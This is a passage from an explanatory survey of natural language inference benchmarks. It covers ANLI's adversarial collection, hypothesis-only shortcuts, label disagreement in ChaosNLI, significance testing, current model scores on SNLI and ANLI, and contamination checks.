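The test sets contain only pairs that the model got wrong and that passed the check. The check is needed because the model can also appear wrong when a worker writes a pair that doesn't fit its assigned label. In the first round, the model's label differed from the writer's on 30% of the hypotheses, but this fell to 18% when counting only hypotheses whose label the checkers confirmed. In the later rounds, about half of the model's apparent errors passed the check.

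The first model was a BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second and third rounds used RoBERTa models also trained on FEVER and data from the earlier rounds. The passages came from Wikipedia, with news, fiction, speech and how-to guides added in the third round. Passages were usually several sentences long, which Nie and colleagues considered an improvement on SNLI's short captions.

In early tests, a RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 92.6% on SNLI, but 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing would score 33%. The below-chance scores overstate the model's weakness, because the researchers had selected pairs that fooled models like this one. The original BERT scored zero on the first round for the same reason.

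Training on ANLI helped. The table shows RoBERTa's scores after it had trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI together, along with those of two hypothesis-only versions:

| Test set | Both sentences | Hypothesis only, same training data | Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6% | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| MultiNLI | 91.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| ANLI round 1 | 73.8% | 49.7% | 33.1% |
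| ANLI round 2 | 48.9% | 46.3% | 29.4% |
| ANLI round 3 | 44.4% | 42.8% | 32.2% |

The last column shows that the clues from SNLI and MultiNLI are useless on ANLI. This is expected, since a worker who wrote "nobody" in a contradiction would seldom have fooled a model that had learned this clue. But ANLI has its own clues. A classifier trained on ANLI's hypotheses could label about half of the first round correctly without the passages. Nie and colleagues describe such results as "slightly above chance", which understates the first-round score.

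On ANLI's second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher with the premise than with the hypothesis alone. In the third round, the hypothesis-only version scored 9.5 points above chance and the full version 11.1. By this measure, ANLI's later rounds were worse than SNLI in 2019, because it was almost impossible to tell from a model's score whether it had used the premise. Nie and colleagues concluded that the test sets were too difficult for the models of the time. They ruled out poor training data as the cause by showing that a RoBERTa trained only on ANLI still scored 86% on MultiNLI.

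The difficulty also depends on which model the workers were trying to fool. XLNet, which was never a target, scored lower than RoBERTa in the first round (67.6%) but higher in the second and third (50.7% and 48.3%), where RoBERTa was the target. The kind of reasoning also changed between rounds. In samples of 500 pairs, 38% of the first round involved numbers or quantities, such as working out someone's age from dates, but only 10% of the third did. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that training on many such pairs makes a model harder to fool with them, so fewer get into the next round. ANLI therefore contains many examples of the reasoning its target models were bad at, and may contain few examples of what they had already learned.

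### How current models do on ANLI

ANLI has stayed difficult for longer than MultiNLI did. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the smaller versions of the model did no better than chance on ANLI. On the third round, the largest version closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result. Four years later, none of the six base models that Madaan and colleagues tested exceeded 70% on that round, even with worked examples in the prompt.

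Smaller models remain well below that. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open models with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters on ANLI's third round. Without examples, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 on macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. The best score with examples was 66.8. Boufouss and colleagues trained a small text model on both SNLI and ANLI. It scored 91% on SNLI but 70%, 57% and 55% on the three rounds of ANLI.

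Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on both MultiNLI and ANLI. They also removed every noun from the sentences. Without nouns, the SNLI pair about a soccer game would become "A with multiple playing" and "Some are playing a". Nobody could reliably judge such a pair, so a model that still does well must be using something other than the intended reasoning. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept:

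$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{score without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{normal score} - \text{chance}}$$

For example, OLMo 3 32B normally scored 89.3% on MultiNLI, 56 points above chance. When the pairs had no nouns, it kept 70% of that advantage, so it still got roughly 72% of them right.

| Model | MultiNLI | Advantage kept without nouns | ANLI, average | Advantage kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
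| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |

ANLI separates these models better than MultiNLI does. The two OLMo models are half a point apart on MultiNLI and ten points apart on ANLI. The best ANLI scores are also far above what the clues in the hypotheses seem to allow, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's hypothesis-only classifier got only 42% to 43% on each round. So models can now use the passages, and the weakness the 2019 results revealed has largely gone away.

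Models probably still have some room to improve. An expert considered only 3% to 4% of ANLI's development pairs ambiguous or debatable, so the labels should allow scores well above 80%. But Grok 4.7 answered only the first 400 items of each test, and none of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, which may already score much higher.

The noun experiment isn't entirely fair to MultiNLI, because ANLI's passages are full of names, places and dates, and removing the nouns may destroy more of the information needed to answer. Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering, also kept nearly the same share on both tests.

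### Removing or balancing the clues

Another approach is to repair the existing data, most simply by deleting the pairs whose labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues warned that this can create new clues. Suppose "no" appears in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 are contradictions, 60 neutral and 40 entailments. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "no" is right 90% of the time. If we delete the 900 contradictions, "no" guarantees that a pair is not a contradiction, and a classifier that answers "neutral" is right 60% of the time, still far better than guessing. To make the word uninformative, we would have to keep 40 pairs for each label and delete the other 880. Thousands of other words also appear disproportionately with one label, and every deletion changes their counts too.

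Filtering algorithms such as AFLite search for clues automatically, so nobody has to list them in advance. But these algorithms can remove ordinary inferences that a good test should include, and people tend to disagree about the pairs that remain after strong filtering.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) balanced the clues by adding pairs instead of deleting them. They had people edit SNLI pairs just enough to change the label. For example, the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" contradicts the premise "A man is repairing a bicycle". Changing the premise to "A man is snoring beside a bicycle" makes the pair an entailment, and changing it to "A man is lying beside a bicycle" makes it neutral. With all three pairs in the dataset, "sleeping" no longer favours any label.

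This should force a model to use the premise, but the results of training on such edited pairs have been disappointing. Huang, Liu and Bowman found in 2020 that models trained on SNLI with edited pairs did not generalise better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data, and were sometimes less robust on challenge sets. This may be because three versions of one scene offer less variety than three different scenes. Edited pairs are more useful for testing whether a model responds to the change, as in Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment with rewritten premises.

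### Changing how people write

If the clues come from the way people write hypotheses, a different writing procedure might avoid them. Gururangan and colleagues suggested instructions that encourage writers to use a wider range of strategies, or a program that warns them when they use an overused one.

In 2020, Bowman and three colleagues at Google compared the usual procedure with four new ones, including some in which writers edited a sentence already in the text box instead of writing one from scratch. All four reduced the clues. But the researchers mainly wanted data that would help models learn other language tasks, and none of the new datasets did this better than the ordinary one. The same year, Vania, Chen and Bowman tried to avoid the writing step by having software find pairs of existing sentences, which people then only had to label. Models trained on these pairs did no better,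 and the researchers concluded that asking people to write hypotheses was still the best known option.

These negative results are about training data. A test set with fewer clues is better even if models learn nothing extra from the pairs, so the editing procedures may be more useful for writing tests than the overall verdict suggests.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can write hypotheses cheaply, but Proebsting and Poliak found that models given SNLI's instructions leave even more clues to the label than people do. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to reduce these clues by forbidding the known ones in the instructions.

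They took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write hypotheses in two styles. In one, the models followed MultiNLI's instructions and had some of its training pairs as examples. In the other, the instructions prohibited the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded every pair on which anyone disagreed. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 "cue-free" ones. These are the ranges across the language models tested:

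| Measure | MultiNLI style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Advantage kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Advantage kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Removing the nouns lowered all eight models' scores more on the cue-free pairs than on the other pairs. When only nouns and verbs were kept, all seven models tested this way lost more on the other pairs. Clues in small words like "not" and "never" would produce this pattern, because those words remain when nouns are removed but disappear when only nouns and verbs are kept. Both styles used the same kind of Wikipedia sentence as premises, so a difference in premises can't explain the result, though it might in the comparison between MultiNLI and ANLI.

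The instructions therefore helped, but they probably did not fix the problem completely. The models kept 37% to 57% of their advantage on the cue-free pairs without nouns, compared with 14% to 38% on ANLI. Some clues may remain, such as word overlap between the sentences, or the pairs may be easier. The sets are also small, a single volunteer checked most of the pairs, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer.

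The new pairs show that current models can draw these inferences without the usual clues. They also cast doubt on what MultiNLI scores now measure. Grok 4.7 scored 72% on MultiNLI but 98% on new pairs in the same style. The new pairs are easier, partly because the researchers kept only those with undisputed labels, but a gap of 26 points suggests that many of Grok's MultiNLI errors come more from where it sets the boundaries between labels than from poor reasoning.

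### Cleaner data or more tests?

Nie and colleagues favour better data, and propose collecting another round whenever models catch up. Gururangan and colleagues, who released the Hard subsets, recommend reporting scores on them as well as on the original test sets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis similarly recommend a hypothesis-only analysis and, where possible, test items written after the models' training data was collected.

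ANLI is the best argument for new data, since it did lower the hypothesis-only scores and models took years to reach 75%. But it is expensive. Workers in the later rounds needed about six tries per passage on average, and other people then had to check the results. A single ANLI score also says little about which abilities a model has gained. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa models trained with and without ANLI on several special-purpose tests:

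| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| SNLI Hard subset | 84.5% | 84.7% |
| Distracting negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Distracting word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |

Nie and colleagues say that training on ANLI seems particularly useful for four of these, including negation and word overlap. RoBERTa's results support this only for numbers and antonyms. The model was as easily distracted by an irrelevant "not" as before, which the ANLI score alone would not show.

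Challenge sets are an easy way to find such gaps, but they have shortcuts too. Liu and colleagues' simple rules work well on the numerical test, so even the largest gain in the table doesn't prove that RoBERTa learned to reason about numbers. A hypothesis-only baseline is even easier to run and works on any NLI dataset, but it misses clues that involve both sentences.

Reporting more scores is the more practical remedy for an existing test set, because deleting or rebalancing pairs tends to move the clues elsewhere in the data. But extra scores on the same pairs can't reveal a problem that all the pairs share. The Hard subset of SNLI still assumes that both sentences describe the same scene, and a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect that assumption. To test whether a model can recognize that two sentences describe different boats, researchers need pairs from separate documents, such as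 those in RefNLI.

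## What do current models' SNLI scores tell us?

A model that scores around 90% on SNLI can usually handle simple sentences about everyday scenes. The score is little help in comparing it with a model that scores 88% or 93%, because differences of this size can come from disputed labels, chance, or how well each model has learned patterns in how SNLI was labelled.

### Is 89% the limit?

Williams and colleagues argued that SNLI left little room for improvement because ESIM scored 86.7% on it, only 2.3 points below the 89.0% rate at which an individual annotator's label matched the gold label.

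Models can score above 89%, and many have, because that figure measures how often one typical person agrees with the gold label, which is the majority vote of five people. One person sometimes misreads a sentence, but the other four usually outvote the mistake. A model trained on half a million pairs can learn what people usually answer, and so predict the vote better than a typical voter.

The 89% is also a generous measure of human agreement, because each person's own vote counts towards the gold label. If two people choose entailment and two choose neutral, the fifth person decides the gold label and then automatically agrees with it. All five annotators agreed on 58.3% of the pairs, and 2.0% have no gold label. Together with the 89.0%, these figures imply that about 59.5% of the gold-labelled pairs had five matching votes, 26% had four and 14.5% had three:

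$$0.595 \times 100\% + 0.26 \times 80\% + 0.145 \times 60\% \approx 89\%$$

In the last group, annotators match the gold label 60% of the time. If we compared each annotator only with the other four and counted a tie as half right, this rate could drop to 30%. Overall agreement would then be about 85%.

### A hundred votes per pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI development pairs. Exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed on the label for each pair. These pairs are part of the ChaosNLI dataset. Workers first had to pass a test on five easy pairs, which about 40% failed.

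The new majority disagreed with the gold label on 25% of the pairs. In one, the premise describes a woman wearing headphones and sitting on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. In another, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that they are "falling to safety". The new votes split evenly between entailment and neutral.

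A model that always gave the most popular answer would therefore get about 378 of these pairs wrong, or 3.8% of the development set. It would score about 96% at most, and slightly lower if some pairs with four matching votes are also mislabeled. To do better, a model would have to predict the original annotators' unusual answers.

These pairs with close votes probably account for more than half of a strong model's errors. One RoBERTa-large model got about 380 of the 1,514 pairs wrong, and another, described below, made about 680 errors on the whole development set. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently, but it suggests an accuracy of about 96% on the remaining pairs.

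The original labels are also too noisy to show that RoBERTa-large is much worse than a crowd at predicting what most people think. Nie and colleagues had a second group of people give 100 more labels to each of 200 of these pairs. The second group's majority matched the gold label 77.5% of the time, only slightly more often than RoBERTa-large, which matched it 74.9% of the time. But the second group's majority matched the first group's majority 94% of the time, compared with 78.7% for RoBERTa-large.

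### Small leads

Even with perfect labels, a score depends partly on which pairs happen to be in the test set. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary with a different random selection. For a model with 90% accuracy on SNLI's 9,824 gold-labelled test pairs, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{9{,}824}} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points. If we treat two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.4 points, so a lead should be at least 0.8 points before we take it seriously. *StructBERT* (2019) set a record of 91.7% with a lead of 0.4 points, or about 39 pairs.

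A paired test can detect smaller differences, because both models label the same sentence pairs. It uses only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 400 of these, and the better model is right on 220 and the other on 180. The lead of 40 is twice the standard error of 20, which is just enough to count as significant. If there are 800 such pairs, split 420 to 380, the standard error is about 28 and the same lead could easily be luck.

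Neither test accounts for differences between training runs. When Boufouss and colleagues trained their graph-based model three times, it scored 89.2%, 89.4% and 90.4%, although two of the runs stopped early.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a much stricter rule that treats a test set of n items as if it had only √n. They chose it to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating their comparison, so it isn't a natural standard for SNLI alone. Under this rule, SNLI's standard error is about 3 points, and even scores of 88% and 94% would count as statistically similar.

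### Current scores

Researchers now test models on SNLI either by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on SNLI's own training pairs, or by prompting a general-purpose language model with instructions and perhaps a few examples.

The highest published score appears to be 94.7%, from *First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train* (Banerjee, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), which added sentence pairs written by a language model to the training data.

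The previous record, 93.1%, comes from *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021) and is less impressive than it looks. The paper lists 9,842 evaluation pairs, the size of the development set, so this is probably not a test score. It also reports only 77.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, RoBERTa-large. But Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, got 93.1% on the development set with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the 2021 paper's baseline runs probably failed, as a few of Aluguvelly's did until a change to the training settings.

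Prompted models have generally scored lower. Madaan and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models did poorly without examples and much better with even one, and the gains levelled off at about ten. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 70% with five examples, a result that *MERGE* replicated. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored slightly above 86.8% with one example per label in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024). The original version of DAM, a small neural network, scored about the same in 2016.

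Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, gave six instruction-following models 12 examples and tested them on 1,000 of SNLI's test pairs. The table compares some of their results with those of the other studies:

| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedSynT5 | SNLI and generated pairs | 94.7% | Banerjee and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large | fine-tuning on SNLI | 93.1% | Aluguvelly |
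| Qwen3.5-0.8B | fine-tuning on SNLI | 91.6% | Boufouss and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 examples | 89.8% | Srikanth and Rudinger |
| ELECTRA-small | fine-tuning on SNLI | 89.1% | Aluguvelly |
| GPT-4o | 12 examples | 88.5% | Srikanth and Rudinger |
| GPT-4o-mini | instructions only | 87.9% | Aluguvelly |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 examples | 82.1% | Srikanth and Rudinger |
| GPT-3.5 | instructions only | 66.7% | Aluguvelly |
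| Qwen3.5-0.8B | no examples or fine-tuning | 34.3% | Boufouss and colleagues |

With only 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about one point, so GPT-4o-mini's lead over GPT-4o means little. The two GPT-3.5 scores differ by 15 points, which shows how much a result can depend on the prompt, although the test pairs also differed. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may score higher.

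### Why a small model can beat a large one

After fine-tuning on SNLI, ELECTRA-small, which has only 14 million parameters, scored higher than GPT-4o-mini did on the same pairs from instructions alone. This is weak evidence that ELECTRA-small is better at inference, because fine-tuning teaches a model how SNLI's annotators used the labels and which clues in the hypotheses predict them. For instance, the model can learn that "males" playing soccer count as men, or that "dog in pool" contradicts a caption about a boy in a field. A prompted model has to work out these conventions from the instructions and examples, unless it has already learned them from SNLI or similar data.

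*Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) reports that BERT scored 90.4% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but 80.4% after training on MultiNLI, which uses the same labels and nearly the same instructions. Familiarity with photo captions contributes to this ten-point difference, as do SNLI's labelling habits and clues.

Disputed gold labels explain only part of the prompted models' disadvantage. On ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs, Madaan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B matched 64.6% of the gold labels and 67.3% of the new majority labels. RoBERTa-large was still 11 points ahead on the new labels. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach models more than the original annotators' mistakes. It may teach them where people generally draw the line between "might be true" and "definitely true".

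The advantage of fine-tuning shrinks when the sentences look less like SNLI's. Aluguvelly made the development pairs more informal by using slang, replacing words with emoji, or adding a filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the hypothesis. These changes were meant to leave the labels the same.

| Change | ELECTRA-small | RoBERTa-large | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 93.1% | 87.9% |
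| Slang | 88.0% | 92.8% | 87.3% |
| Filler | 80.2% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| Emoji | 80.9% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| All three | 75.9% | 82.1% | 81.6% |

The fillers had little effect on GPT-4o-mini but lowered ELECTRA-small's score by nearly nine points. For example, ELECTRA-small labelled "boys play football deadass" as contradicting a premise about two boys playing football. The emoji results are harder to interpret, because ELECTRA-small's vocabulary contains no emoji and one emoji can stand for several words. The weakness was easy to fix. After training on informal examples, and with a program that turned emoji back into words, ELECTRA-small scored 88.9% on the pairs with all three changes.

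In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) argues that language models reach human-level scores on sentence pairs like those they trained on, but do worse on other data because they recognise patterns instead of reasoning more deeply. The NLI studies he cites are from 2024 or earlier and mostly test BERT and similar models, so they support this claim better for those models than for current ones.

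### Could the models have seen the answers?

SNLI's test labels have been public since 2015, so they may be in a language model's training data. A model trained on them could score highly by remembering them. A model that had seen only the training pairs might still have learned patterns in SNLI that hint at the labels, and its score shouldn't be treated as that of a model new to the task.

The most direct evidence comes from Madaan and colleagues, who studied contamination in two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that they had trained to see how NLI scores change during training. For each SNLI pair, they measured how much of the text belonged to a sequence of eight tokens that also occurred in the training data. If the models had benefited from contamination, they should have scored higher on the full set than on the pairs with little or no overlap, but there was virtually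 no difference.

Many pairs overlapped with the training data. Madaan and colleagues suspect this is because the premises come from public captions, which don't reveal the label on their own.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The 8-billion-parameter model didn't exceed chance on SNLI during this training, so any contamination clearly hadn't helped it, and only the larger model provides a real test. SNLI's hypotheses average only 8.3 words, so a search for eight-token sequences could miss many of them. The result also doesn't apply to models whose training data is secret, such as GPT-4o.

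The scores give some indirect evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised the test labels should score well above GPT-4o's 88.5%. It should also reproduce the doubtful gold labels in ChaosNLI, whereas Llama 3.1 405B's answers matched the new majority labels slightly more often. Neither result rules out partial contamination, but both make it unlikely that these models memorised most of the answers.

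### Checking the parts of an answer

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a model's answer for a whole hypothesis fits its answers for the parts. They had Llama 3 8B split each hypothesis into simple statements called atoms. One premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". Its atoms include "There are two people", "There are two people who are men" and "There are people cutting grass".

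Each model first judged which atoms really followed from the hypothesis, then compared those atoms with the premise. Its answers counted as consistent if they obeyed these rules:

- If it labels the whole hypothesis an entailment, it must label every atom an entailment.
- If it labels the whole hypothesis a contradiction, it must label at least one atom a contradiction.
- If it labels the whole hypothesis neutral, it must label at least one atom neutral and none a contradiction.

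The last column of the table multiplies a model's accuracy by its consistency on the pairs it got right:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistent when right | Consistent when wrong | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 86.8% | 59.8% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 89.5% | 46.3% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 85.9% | 54.4% | 72% |
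| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 80.4% | 46.9% | 66% |

Even when the models chose the right label, their answers about the atoms conflicted with it in 10% to 20% of cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have similar accuracy, but GPT-4o was much more consistent when it was wrong. Some of its "errors" may therefore be coherent readings that differ from the annotators'.

Some inconsistencies are not failures of reasoning, though. The rule for contradictions has exceptions. If only one of two girls, Ann and Beth, is wearing a hat, the claim that both are wearing one must be false, although either half of it could be true by itself. Splitting a sentence can also hide who it is about, because an atom such as "Someone is sleeping" need not refer to the man in the caption. Some atoms are awkward, like "The method of cutting grass is by hand", and Srikanth and Rudinger accept that atoms may be harder to judge than whole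 sentences.

### What SNLI is still useful for

Researchers still use SNLI when they need many simple, labelled sentence pairs. In 2026, Boufouss and colleagues tested graph-based inference using SNLI as the easy benchmark and Adversarial NLI as the hard one. Their SNLI results showed that the graphs kept most of the information in simple captions. The results couldn't show whether adding general knowledge to the graphs helped, because the model scored 89.2% with it and 89.5% without it.

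Researchers can also use SNLI scores to track a model's progress during training. Madaan and colleagues found that their larger model's SNLI score rose fairly steadily as training continued, while the smaller model's score fluctuated too much to be useful.

ChaosNLI also uses some of SNLI's disputed pairs to test whether a model can predict how the 100 votes are divided. On the parachute pair, for example, the model should give entailment and neutral about half the probability each. Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the votes and the model's probabilities on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Two groups of people were 0.06 apart on the SNLI pairs, while the best model was 0.22 from the human votes. Madaan and colleagues found that larger language models come closer, but not as close as a second group of people. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) used these pairs to study how to align language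 models with ambiguous human labels.

To rank strong models, developers first moved from SNLI to collections of language tasks such as GLUE, which includes MultiNLI, and then mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that among the papers introducing major large language models, only GPT-3's included an NLI score. The benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, many of them from developers' own reports, instead test knowledge, reasoning, coding, factual accuracy, and how well models handle long documents and act as agents.

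Many of these newer tests have the same problem as SNLI. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell the models apart reliably. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but benchmarks that experts put together resisted saturation better.
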